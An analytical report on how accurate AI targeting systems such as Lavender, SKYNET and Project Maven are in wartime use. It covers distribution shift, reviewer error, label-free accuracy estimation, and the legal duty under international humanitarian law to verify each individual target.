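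In the knee study, most of the apparent benefit of the classifier's help came from the images whose correct answers were most doubtful. The help appeared to add 4.9 points to the students' accuracy across all 50 images. Measured against the repository's labels, the gain was 7.7 points on the 23 images that the panel could not classify clearly and 2.5 points on the other 27.

A reviewer's reliability can also differ between groups. Fiedler used Youden's J, which is s − q in the notation above, to measure how well one language model judged another's answers to exam questions. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that approves right and wrong answers equally often. The judge scored 0.64 on mathematics and 0.18 on biology. In one of the two subjects, correcting a comparison of two models with the judge's error rates on only one model's answers led to a confident conclusion that the worse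 model was better.

Reviewers are likely to make more mistakes on the doubtful names, which complicates any attempt to correct the 90 percent. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) addresses the same problem in estimating how much banned material an online platform carries. If labelers make more errors on items with high risk scores, their error rate on a conveniently chosen test set will be misleading, and so will any correction based on it.

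On a target list, the doubtful names would more often be the ones with low ratings. Suppose the reviewers judge the 250 high-rated names perfectly but confirm half of the wrong names among the 50 near the threshold. If they mark 30 of those 50 as correct, only 10 are actually members, and the true precision of the whole sample is 83 percent. An army that tested its reviewers only on clear cases would find no mistakes and would leave the 90 percent uncorrected, even though four out of five names near the threshold were wrong.

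## Why can the measured accuracy stop holding after approval?

Even without sampling error or reviewer mistakes, the Israeli analysts' 90 percent figure would describe only one list, which the software produced on a particular date, using a particular threshold and definition of an operative. According to the officers, the army relied on the figure when it acted on later lists. Those lists would have been equally accurate only if nothing that affects accuracy had changed.

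A change, after testing, in the people, data or conditions that a system has to deal with is a distribution shift. Four kinds matter for a target list:

- The system may rate different people, which is covariate shift. The mix of records changes, but a man with any given set of records is as likely to be a member as before. An army might test its software in a city where most people have long phone histories and then use it in farming villages, where sparser records leave more people close to the threshold.
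- The base rate may change, which is label shift. Members look the same in the data as they did before, and so do non-members, but their proportions differ. This happens if many fighters die or leave the area.
- The link between the features and membership may change, which is concept drift. Replacing a phone every few months might be a sign of militancy in peacetime and mean very little in a war in which everybody loses phones.
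- The definition of a target may change. Everyone's behaviour and records stay the same, but some nominations that used to count as wrong now count as right, or the reverse. An army might decide to treat policemen as operatives.

These kinds overlap because a change in the base rate also affects what the features indicate. If most members leave, a man with ten suspicious features is less likely to be a member than before. Label shift is the special case in which people with the same label have the same distribution of features in both populations, according to *Efficient Inference under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025). *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) explains that this does not hold under concept drift. Analysts can therefore tell the two apart by comparing records from before and after the change,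 separately for confirmed members and confirmed non-members, if they have enough confirmed cases of each.

### Lower thresholds and a wider definition

An army can make its accuracy estimate obsolete by changing the settings, such as the rating threshold for targets. B. told +972 Magazine that on a day without targets "we attacked at a lower threshold". Lowering the threshold adds only names with lower ratings than those already on the list.

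Suppose 90 percent of the 10,000 names on a first list are correct. The army then lowers the threshold and gets 27,000 more names, of which 60 percent are correct.

| | Names | Correct | Wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First list | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 90% |
| Added names | 27,000 | 16,200 | 10,800 | 60% |
| Combined list | 37,000 | 25,200 | 11,800 | 68% |

The combined list is as long as Lavender's at its reported peak, but the split and the 60 percent are invented. An officer who still trusted the original figure would expect 3,700 wrong names on the list, less than a third of the number it would actually contain.

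A new sample from the combined list would show that accuracy had fallen to 68 percent. But the decision to lower the threshold should depend on the accuracy of the 27,000 names it adds, because the first 10,000 would be on the list either way. Four in ten of the added names are wrong, and the combined figure is higher only because it includes the more accurate first list. The gap between the combined accuracy and that of the added names is wider in the earlier example of a million people. Lowering the threshold there reduced precision from 90.3 to 71.2 percent, but only 6,000 of the 13,760 added names were members, which is fewer than half.

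B.'s account does not prove that Lavender's accuracy fell in this way. He did not say how far the threshold moved, and +972 does not say whether the days with a lower threshold came before or after the sample check. If the analysts took their sample on a day with a lower threshold, the 90 percent figure already reflected the doubtful names, and lists from other days were probably more accurate. Still, one figure was probably not right for every threshold the officers used.

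According to B., the army also at times used a broader definition of an operative that included police officers and civil defence workers. Suppose this adds 4,000 names to the first list of 10,000, and that 3,000 of them are police officers or civil defence workers and 1,000 have no connection with Hamas. Under the old definition, 9,000 of the 14,000 names are correct, or 64 percent. Under the new one, 12,000 are correct, or 86 percent. Analysts who repeated the check with the new definition would find only a small drop in accuracy, although the list now contained 5,000 people outside the military wing instead of 1,000.

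The same problem arises in commercial software. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes changes in how people measure a model's performance, such as a redefined outcome, from changes in the performance itself. An army could tell them apart by judging the old and new samples under both definitions.

### Fewer members to find

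Precision can also fall when the software, the threshold and the definition all stay the same. Bayes' rule, which relates the chance of membership after a nomination to the chance before it, shows why. If b is the base rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then

precision = rb / [rb + f(1 − b)]

The numerator is the share of the population who are members and whom the system nominates. The denominator adds the share who are nominated non-members.

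In the earlier example, 30,000 of 1,000,000 people are members, recall is 60 percent and the false positive rate is 0.2 percent. If the number of members falls to 5,000 and both rates stay the same, the system nominates 3,000 members (60 percent of 5,000) and 1,990 other people (0.2 percent of 995,000). Precision falls from 90 percent to 60 percent (3,000 out of 4,990).

| Members per million | Correct nominations | Wrong nominations | Precision |
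|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 18,000 | 1,940 | 90.3% |
| 20,000 | 12,000 | 1,960 | 86.0% |
| 10,000 | 6,000 | 1,980 | 75.2% |
| 5,000 | 3,000 | 1,990 | 60.1% |
| 1,000 | 600 | 1,998 | 23.1% |

As members become rarer, the number of correct nominations falls, but the number of wrong ones hardly changes because every row has nearly a million non-members. A nomination always multiplies the odds that a person is a member by r/f, which is 300. Odds of 3 to 97 therefore become about 9 to 1, while odds of 5 to 995 become only 1.5 to 1.

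A fall from 30,000 members to 5,000 is drastic. If membership fell only to 20,000, precision would drop by about four points. That is roughly the margin of error for a sample of 300, and an army could reasonably ignore the drop.

The base rate can also rise in one place while falling in another. One of +972's sources said that by the time Israeli brigades entered Gaza, fewer civilians were left in the north. If half of the non-members leave an area and all the members stay, precision there rises from 90 to about 95 percent. But the people who left lower the base rate wherever they go, and some of them are still on the list by mistake.

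Officers who need more targets may respond to a shorter list by lowering the threshold, which can make the list much less accurate. In the example, the list shrinks from 19,940 names to 4,990. If officers lowered the threshold until the list had 20,000 names, at most a quarter of them could be correct, because only 5,000 members are left in the population.

### Why a war makes these changes likely

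An army that attacks its clearest cases first is left with less clear ones. According to +972's sources, the first several thousand people whom officers had tracked to their homes were members of Hamas's elite Nukhba force, its anti-tank operatives and anyone who had entered Israel on 7 October. The rest of Lavender's names came later. B. recalled that "we finished [killing] our targets very quickly".

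In the earlier example, 96 percent of high-rated names are correct but only 60 percent of those near the threshold. Suppose a list has 10,000 of the first and 2,000 of the second. After the army has killed 8,000 of the high-rated people, 2,000 names remain in each group, and precision among the remaining names has fallen from 90 to 78 percent, even though the software has not changed any ratings.

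However, officers may not have worked in order of rating. The officer A. said that the army could attack anyone in the tracking system as soon as he came home. Attacking men in that order could be less accurate, because during a ground war fighters may spend less time at home than men who are not involved in the fighting. Suppose that in one week half of the 9,000 members on a list come home, and so do nine tenths of the 1,000 men on it by mistake. The army would find 4,500 members and 900 others, so about 17 percent of its strikes would be aimed at the wrong man, although only 10 percent of the list was wrong. These proportions are invented, but a sample of the list, however large, could not reveal this kind of effect.

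War also changes the records of people who have nothing to do with the fighting. "In war, Palestinians change phones all the time," one source told +972, adding that people give a phone to a friend or a wife, or lose it. Frequent changes of phone and address, two of the suspicious features in the 2021 book, would not be much use in a population that had fled its homes.

An invented example shows how a feature such as frequent phone replacement can lose its value in wartime. Suppose that in peacetime 40 percent of members and 2 percent of everyone else replace their phones every few months. If 3 percent of the population are members, a person with this habit has a 38 percent chance of being a member. If in wartime 80 percent of members and 60 percent of everyone else do it, the chance falls to 4 percent. Software that still gave the habit its old weight would raise the ratings of most of the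 population.

Nobody has published Lavender's features, and its developers may have removed or adjusted the ones that the war made useless. The IDF says the database is "regularly updated and its data verified". Updating could correct the name of a phone's owner, but to correct the weight of a feature, the developers would also need recent examples of people whose membership they had confirmed.

According to +972, the army's databases and house-locating programs became less reliable because most homes were destroyed and almost the entire population was displaced. This was one reason the army stopped mass-producing junior targets for attack at home.

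An armed group can also deliberately change the habits that the system uses to identify its members. If half of the members the system used to find stop using phones, recall in the earlier example falls from 60 to 30 percent and precision from 90 to 82 percent. If their old phones also pass to relatives and strangers, and wrong nominations double as a result, precision falls to about 70 percent. The army could not correct for this just by updating the base rate in Bayes' formula, because recall and the false positive rate would have changed.

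### Estimating accuracy without new verdicts

Checking more nominations is the direct way to discover any of these changes. An army whose analysts examine every name gets new evidence of the system's accuracy every day. According to the officers, the approval ended these checks, because officers then confirmed only that a target was male.

The army would still learn the truth about some men, for example when a strike led to an investigation, but those men would not be typical. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) addresses a similar pair of problems: the population has changed, and outcomes are known only for cases that earlier decisions selected. On hospital records, its method tracked a model's true error more accurately than methods that corrected for only one of the two problems. The method assumes that selection depended only on features in the data, but an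 army may well choose which strikes to investigate based on other things, such as press reports.

Much recent research tries to estimate accuracy without new verdicts. The simplest method averages the probabilities that a classifier attaches to its answers on new data. This average estimates the accuracy if the probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that answers given with 90 percent confidence are right about 90 percent of the time. Lavender's rating could be used this way only if it was a calibrated probability, which nobody has shown.

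Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, found that average confidence can be a very poor estimate of a detector's error rate. They used 71 radar recordings of ships and buoys off Yantai in China, made over three days of varying seas in November 2022. For each of eight training recordings, they trained a detector on that recording, applied it to the other 70 and compared the estimated error rates with the true ones. When the detector only had to tell a target from the background, average confidence and four related methods were off by 27 to 32 percentage points on average. The estimates were usually too optimistic, because the detector stayed confident when it was wrong. These error figures give equal weight to each band of true error rates, so they emphasise the recordings on which the detector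 did worst, which are also the cases in which users most need a warning.

Zang and colleagues' own two methods gave estimates that were off by only 3.8 and 2.2 points with two classes to distinguish, and by 9.5 and 6.2 points with five. They compare the detector's output with the proportions of targets and background in the training data. If the detector reports far more targets than those proportions allow, some of the reports must be wrong. But the methods work only if the true proportions have stayed roughly the same, and there is no assurance of that with a target list. If the number of members falls from 30,000 to 5,000, an analyst who assumes there are still 30,000 will conclude from the shorter list that the software is missing members, and will have no reason to suspect that four in ten of the remaining names are wrong.

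Classifiers tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones, so Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, adjust the confidence scores for each class separately, which also lets them estimate precision. This matters for target lists, where members are the rare class. In tests covering six tasks and 6,572 settings, their method reduced the estimation error in real-world classification by 43 percent compared with earlier methods. They mainly consider changes in how images are acquired, such as a hospital using a different scanning protocol. Switching to a different interception system might be a similar change, but it is much less clear that the method would work after a population had fled.

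Leest and colleagues show why the cause of a change in the data matters, using a model that predicts which customers of a music streaming service will cancel. If recorded listening falls, either customers are listening less and are more likely to cancel, or a fault has dropped listening records and the customers have not changed. The researchers simulated both cases, and a mixture, and tried to estimate the model's F1 score, a number between 0 and 1 that combines precision and recall.

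The table gives the average error of three estimates. The first assumes that the old score still holds. The second, reweighting, gives more weight to old cases that resemble the new data, which assumes covariate shift. The third, optimal transport, pairs each new customer with an old one and uses the old customer's known outcome, which assumes that the records have changed but the outcomes have not.

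| What changed | Assume no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Records went missing | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method was accurate when its assumption was right, but did worse than assuming no change when its assumption was wrong or when both changes happened together. An army faces the same ambiguity when a man's phone goes silent, because he may have left the armed group or the network may be down.

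Leest and colleagues propose recording which data operations have failed, reproducing those failures on old cases with known outcomes, and reweighting for the change in population. On streaming data with simulated missing records, the method cut the error in the estimated F1 score from 0.11 to 0.07. But in a twelve-week illustration, it missed a sharp deterioration in week eight, when the share of customers cancelling nearly doubled from the week before. They did not establish the cause.

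Some changes cannot be detected without new labels. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) explains that if the link between features and outcomes changes while the features stay the same, any statistic calculated from the features alone also stays the same. Suppose a hundred men leave an armed group but keep calling the friends they made in it. Their records look as they did before, so only evidence from outside the records could show that their nominations are now wrong. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that, without new labels, useful guarantees for each class separately require a restriction on how the population may change, such as allowing only covariate shift or only label shift.

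The base rate shows how much depends on such a restriction. If only the base rate has changed, an army can calculate the new one from the share of people whom the system nominates:

b = (share nominated − f) / (r − f)

With 4,990 nominations per million people, a recall of 60 percent and a false positive rate of 0.2 percent, the estimated share of members is 0.5 percent, or 5,000 people, which is correct. The army would then know that precision had fallen to 60 percent without checking any names. But the system could also make 4,990 nominations if there were still 30,000 members and damaged phone networks had left it with less data on everyone. It might then nominate 4,500 members and 490 other people, and precision would still be 90 percent. *Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025) calls estimating a changed base rate infeasible without assumptions about the kind of shift.

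### When an old estimate remains usable

An estimate can still hold after something changes. According to *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of the field, methods that compare old and new data can detect shifts that have no effect on a model's overall performance. Zang and colleagues found that average confidence was fairly accurate when the detector's mix of answers stayed close to the true mix. In some of Leest and colleagues' tests on loan data, assuming that nothing had changed gave a better estimate of the F1 score than any of the corrections.

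Researchers have also built alarms meant to tell harmful shifts from harmless ones. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents one that needs no new labels and has a mathematical guarantee under certain assumptions about the shift. *Suitability Filter* (2025) describes a test of whether a classifier's accuracy on new, unlabelled data is within a chosen margin of its earlier test accuracy. The result is "suitable" if the test can confirm this and "inconclusive" if it can't.

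An army would have to choose carefully what such an alarm measures. In the base-rate example, as the number of members falls from 30,000 to 5,000, overall accuracy (the share of the whole population that the system classifies correctly) rises from 98.6 to 99.6 percent, while precision falls from 90 to 60 percent. An alarm set to overall accuracy would not go off, because almost everyone is a non-member and the system classifies nearly all of them correctly.

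The 90 percent could have remained a fair estimate if the threshold and definition stayed fixed, the base rate changed only modestly, and the strikes came within days of the check. If the officer E. is right that mass strikes on junior militants lasted only a week or two, the figure had less time to go out of date. But people were displaced rapidly during those weeks and, by B.'s account, the threshold kept changing. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that testing must establish how a system's behaviour may change over time and in different environments, and that data from one conflict may be unsuitable for testing a system used in another. Data from an earlier month of the same war may be unsuitable too, because conditions can change as much between months as between conflicts.

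An outdated estimate does far less damage when analysts still examine every name. If precision fell from 90 to 60 percent, careful analysts would reject four names in ten instead of one, and they would mainly lose time. A check that only confirms a target is male gives a much weaker signal that precision has fallen. The army assumed that a woman on Lavender's list was a mistake, so the share of women on each list was a rough indicator of its errors. If one wrong name in ten was a woman, a list that was 90 percent correct would contain 1 percent women, and a list 60 percent correct would contain 4 percent. Officers who kept count could have noticed the difference within a few hundred names.

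## Have other targeting systems been less accurate in use than in tests?

Nobody has published a second measurement of Lavender's accuracy, so evidence on whether systems stay as accurate as they were in tests comes from elsewhere, nearly all of it American. Object-recognition software from Project Maven, the US military's main AI targeting programme, became much less accurate when the military used it on new terrain. An experimental Air Force system also became less accurate when its testers changed the conditions. Only test results are public for SKYNET, a National Security Agency (NSA) programme that rated phone users in Pakistan, but they imply that most of the people it flagged were probably not the people the NSA was looking for.

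### SKYNET's seven couriers

SKYNET is much older than Lavender, but it is the closest American parallel because it also rated people by their phone records. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces NSA slides dated June 2012 that describe a search for couriers who worked for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. The NSA started with seven phones that it believed couriers used and looked for others that "behave similarly" among about 55 million phones seen in Pakistan that had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. It described each phone by 80 features, including measures of travel and of incoming calls.

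To test a classifier, the analysts trained it on six of the seven couriers' phones and 100,000 random ones, which they assumed did not belong to couriers. They checked whether it could find the seventh, and repeated this with each courier left out in turn. At a threshold that caught half of the couriers, the classifier wrongly flagged 0.18 percent of the random phones, and 0.008 percent after the analysts added more training examples.

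Both figures are false positive rates, so the number of people wrongly flagged depends on how many the classifier rates. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* calculated that 0.18 percent of 55 million phones is about 99,000. At 0.008 percent it would be 4,400. Precision also depends on how many couriers there were, which is unknown. The table assumes that the classifier would find half of them.

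| Couriers among 55 million phones | Couriers found | Precision at 0.18% | Precision at 0.008% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.05% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5% | 53% |

Al-Qaeda's leaders probably had far fewer than 10,000 couriers, so even at the lower rate most of the flagged phones would have belonged to people who were not couriers.

The test also gives only rough estimates of the rates. The 0.008 percent rate is eight of 100,000 random phones, and the Wilson interval for it corresponds to between 2,200 and 8,700 wrongly flagged phones out of 55 million. The estimate for couriers is much rougher, because a classifier that found four out of seven could have a true recall anywhere from 25 to 84 percent.

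The choice of comparison phones also made a large difference. A simpler detector rated phones by their distance from the average courier. In initial experiments, it missed 10 to 20 percent of couriers and wrongly flagged the same share of other people. The analysts found it "much worse" against phones that had stayed within Pakistan and Afghanistan, which were the ones they planned to search. At a threshold that caught half of the couriers, one version flagged 20 percent of the other phones and another flagged 43 percent.

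Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, criticised the testing after the news site Ars Technica examined the slides. He said there were very few known terrorists to train and test a model with, and that a test on the training records would be worthless. The analysts did leave each courier out of the training data when testing on that courier, which partly answers his criticism. But it is not clear from the slides whether they also used different random phones for training and testing. If they didn't, the classifier could have memorised those phones, and the measured false positive rate would be too low.

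Ball also told SC Magazine that the training data was unrepresentative (*Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people?*). This criticism is harder to rebut, because seven couriers the NSA already knew about may not resemble the ones it had missed. The extra training examples may have made this worse. The analysts took them from intelligence reports containing the word "courier" and kept only phones with "interesting" travel patterns, so they partly chose the examples for the behaviour that the classifier was supposed to discover.

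The analysts then rated all 55 million phones. Of the 500 with the highest ratings, 21 were already under NSA surveillance, when chance would have produced fewer than one. This is evidence that the ratings picked up something. But people under surveillance are not necessarily couriers, and the slides contain no assessment of the other 479. The analysts thought the highest-rated phone among those that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to an Al Jazeera journalist. They also listed him as a member of al-Qaeda, without giving evidence on the slide. A reporter who travels to interview militants could easily leave the same phone records as a courier.

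How the NSA used the ratings is unknown. Another set of NSA slides, also published by The Intercept, lists the courier models as one of several kinds of analysis, with analysts sorting the results. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* calls it unlikely that officials chose targets from SKYNET alone, and much more likely that such ratings were one of several sources of intelligence. The 99,000 is therefore an estimate of wrongly flagged phones, not of people attacked. Neither the slides nor the coverage of them includes results from later use, so there are none to compare with the tests.

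### The Air Force experiment of 2021

In the Air Force case, the software's own confidence did not reveal that it had started to fail. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, picked up by Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Radar Sweep* (2021), reports a talk by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official. He described experimental target-recognition software that had worked well under ideal conditions, with data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. The testers then gave it data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said that the software was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but that its own estimate was 90 percent.

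An officer who trusted the Air Force software's confidence would have expected about 100 mistakes in 1,000 identifications, but the software made about 750. Zang and colleagues' radar detectors also stayed confident when they were wrong. Lavender's 90 percent figure is different because analysts reportedly measured it by checking names. A check like that would have caught the Air Force software's mistakes if the testers had run it on the new data.

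Simpson gave no figure for the software's original accuracy, so the size of the drop is unknown. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, and his account does not show which change caused the trouble. He blamed the training data, not the algorithm, and did not think the Air Force should give up on AI for detecting targets. Developers of self-driving cars can fix gaps in their training data by collecting more pictures of pedestrians and traffic lights, but it is much harder to photograph Chinese or Russian missiles from every angle. The software was still experimental, so the drop was between two tests, not between a test and use in war.

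### Project Maven in new terrain

Maven had the same problem in operations. The Pentagon launched it in 2017 to find objects in drone video. It has since grown into the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines many sources of intelligence and helps officers choose targets.

Much of what is public about Maven's accuracy comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a book on the program in 2026. She discussed her findings with The Wire China, and Kraus (2026) reviewed the book in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*. Other figures come from Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, Air & Space Forces Magazine, and *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, which summarizes a 2024 Bloomberg report.

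| Setting | Software alone | Human analysts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle East, one week into combat trials, 2017 | about 80% accuracy | not given | Trajectory Magazine |
| Somalia, early use | less than half of detections correct | not given | Kraus |
| Test reported in 2021 | 44% precision | about 85% | Air & Space Forces Magazine |
| Tests reported in 2024 | about 60% of objects identified | 84% | *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* |
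| Philippines | 30% accuracy or lower | not given | The Wire China |
| Ukraine, early in the 2022 invasion | 10 to 30% detection score | not given | The Wire China |

The 44 percent figure measures precision, while "objects identified" sounds more like recall, so the percentages don't show whether the software improved between 2021 and 2024. None of these sources gives a sample size. Manson also told The Wire China that Maven's team struggled to test its algorithms, partly because it had no baseline for human performance. The early 80 percent looks optimistic next to the result from Somalia, where special operators at first found the software useless and disconnected it, but the two results come from different places and may not count the same errors.

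The best evidence that accuracy fell in use comes from the Philippines and Ukraine, because the algorithms had become good enough in the desert before the military moved them to places that looked different. In the Philippines the objects were unfamiliar and the background was mostly green. In Ukraine the algorithms could not recognise tanks, or anything in snow, and could not tell an intact tank from one that had lost its turret.

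The scores in Ukraine began to recover after the military collected satellite images of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv and had its contractors retrain the algorithms. Manson gives no figure for the recovery and stresses that it took time. It was evidently enough to be useful, because by May 2022 the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing possible targets to Ukraine. Kraus reports that the corps passed on 267 with Maven's help on its busiest day. An estimate from the desert would have misled officers most in the opening weeks of the war, when they had little local data to correct it.

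The 18th Airborne Corps began trying out Maven for targeting in 2020. In a 2021 test, the AI alone reached 44 percent precision and analysts alone about 85 percent, according to an official named O'Callaghan quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine. When analysts used the AI to decide where to look, they exceeded 95 percent and took about an hour instead of more than five. These results are a strong argument for using the tool to assist analysts, but if commanders had accepted its outputs without review, 56 of every 100 identifications would have been wrong.

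People make such mistakes without software too, as the analysts' score of 85 percent shows. Kraus mentions a US drone strike in Kabul in 2021 that killed ten civilians and did not involve Maven. An army needs to know whether software and reviewers together do better than what it had before, and it can't learn that from the figure for the software alone.

Newer information about Maven's accuracy doesn't include percentages. In 2023 the military began a large effort to collect images of Chinese ships, and it has since shown the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that can recognise a Chinese destroyer. But Manson told The Wire China that accuracy at sea is "not where anyone would want it to be", and that a little ocean spray on a boat's only camera can disrupt tracking.

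GZERO Media (2026), citing Manson, reports that Maven went from processing about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 after the military added large language models. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson explains that these models speed up the steps towards a decision but do not find targets in images. She is concerned that the faster pace is eroding the ability to cross-check. One officer in her book described agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." If reviewers work like that, the precision of the software alone is a better guide to the accuracy of the final list than the 95 percent from the test.

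All of these figures concern objects such as tanks and ships, which analysts can usually check by looking at an image. Analysts can't check membership of an armed group that way, so Maven's percentages can't be used to estimate Lavender's.

### The school at Minab

A fact about a single target can go out of date, just as an accuracy figure can. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. UN and Iranian officials said the strike killed at least 168 people, more than 100 of them children under 12 (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*), though other counts differ somewhat. US investigators think American forces were probably responsible.

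The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Livingstone cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, which found that the building had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. The US had listed the building as a naval facility, and the listing was presumably correct at first.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises Los Angeles Times reporting on the investigation. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the official database from which the military develops its targets, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected the database entry.

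The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the wall had been standing for at least three years, and a reviewer could have noticed the separation by comparing the imagery with older images.

The original listing went out of date, as the results of a sample check can. It recorded what somebody had found at one time, but later officers treated it as current. The repeated reviews did not help, because checking the same record again can confirm only that the record exists. They may have made matters worse if each one left the impression that somebody had recently verified the building.

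A target list can quickly become less accurate if nobody updates it. Suppose an army examines 1,000 sites and finds 950 correctly listed. If 2 percent of the correct sites change use each year, about 776 entries will still be correct after ten years. If only half a percent change use each year, about 904 will be. According to the Los Angeles Times, some target data that the US used in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old.

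There were ways to catch the mistake. According to Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026), officers are supposed to consult imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency when the information on a target is outdated. Commanders can also ask for vetting, an optional check on the underlying intelligence, but it is unclear whether they did. Journalists later used only public sources to identify the building as a school.

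Nobody has shown that AI had any part in choosing this building. US officials have confirmed using AI in the campaign to process intelligence and help analysts identify potential targets. The Decoder reports that Maven, which has Anthropic's Claude language model embedded in it, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but the report does not establish that the school was one of them. Völkerrechtsblog describes Maven's involvement in this strike only as possible. The New York Times reported that an internal US inquiry attributed the misidentification to human error, not to the technology.

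The strike is therefore weak evidence about the accuracy of AI nominations, and matters more as evidence about their inputs. Software that draws on a database with an outdated entry will repeat the mistake, and at 1,000 targets a day reviewers have less time to notice it. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could also help, by automatically comparing targets with public services such as Google Maps and flagging doubtful sites for a person to review.

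### Few records of what strikes hit

To measure precision from past strikes, investigators would need a random sample of strikes and a record of what each target was supposed to be and what it turned out to be. Journalists and officials investigated the Minab strike because of its death toll, so it is not a random sample.

Existing records often don't show how accurate the targeting was. Just Security refers to documents showing that US officials classified the vast majority of people killed in drone strikes as "unknown". Suppose an army deliberately targeted 100 men, and investigators confirm 20 as militants and 5 as civilians and record the other 75 as unknown. The precision of the target list could then be anything from 20 to 95 percent.

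It can be difficult to find out what happened in a strike even when the software's role is public. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an incident during the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, who later told NPR that they were on their way home from work at an olive press. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but its accuracy figures do not cover whether the occupants were a legitimate target.

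Shabibi's analysis of American strikes in Somalia, published by the monitoring group Airwars, measures harm to civilians, not how many nominations were correct. The number of US strikes that Maven's algorithms aided is still classified, so outsiders can't calculate what share of them hit the intended kind of target.

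## What does the law require to be verified about each target?

The verification rules in the law of armed conflict require an attacker to establish certain facts about the particular person or object under attack. The law sets no minimum accuracy for a list of targets. An army could know the exact precision of its software without having established any of those facts.

### The treaty rules

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. An army may direct its attacks only at military objectives, a term that lawyers often use for fighters as well as for objects such as tanks and bases. Four rules cover verification, doubt and harm to civilians:

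- Article 57(2)(a)(i) obliges the planners of an attack, and anyone who decides on it, to do everything feasible to verify the target. They must check that it is a military objective, and neither civilian nor under special protection. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, taking both military and humanitarian considerations into account.
- Under Article 50(1), a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Article 52(3) creates a similar presumption for houses, schools and other objects that normally have a civilian use.
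- Article 57(2)(b) requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection, or that the harm to civilians would be excessive.
- Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii) prohibit an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. This is the proportionality rule.

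The Protocol binds the states that have joined it, which numbered 169 by April 2010, according to *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010), published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The United States and Israel are not parties, but they are still bound by customary law, which arises from the general practice of states and includes the duty to verify targets. The United States generally accepts the Protocol's main targeting provisions as custom, according to Schmitt and Schauss's *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (2019). The ICRC notes that the customary rules on the conduct of hostilities apply both to wars between states and to wars against armed groups, so the duty doesn't depend on how lawyers classify the war in Gaza.

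Lawyers disagree about who is a lawful target in a war against an armed group. Schmitt and Schauss think an army may attack any member of an organised armed group except medical and religious personnel. The ICRC's guidance limits this to members with a "continuous combat function". Under the guidance, a member without that function counts as a civilian, and an army may attack him only while he is taking a direct part in the fighting.

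A sample check that tests only whether people belong to the armed group would therefore count some people as correct targets even though the army may not attack them. The group's medics are among them, as are fighters who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Such a fighter is still a member of the group but is no longer a lawful target.

### A duty about a particular person

In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026), a professor of international law, breaks the duty to verify into four tasks. If software nominated a man as a target, analysts would have to gather information about him and assess how reliable it is, for example by asking whether the phone in the records is his. They would then have to decide whether the facts make him a lawful target, and confirm that the person they are about to attack is the same man. Sari calls this last task individuation.

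His argument that the duty concerns individual targets starts from the text of Article 57, which requires attackers to verify "the objectives to be attacked". A commander may know that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives, but he still has to find out whether the vehicle on his sensor is a launcher or a lorry. In the same way, an officer who knows that an estimated nine in ten men on a list are militants still doesn't know whether the man he is about to attack is a militant.

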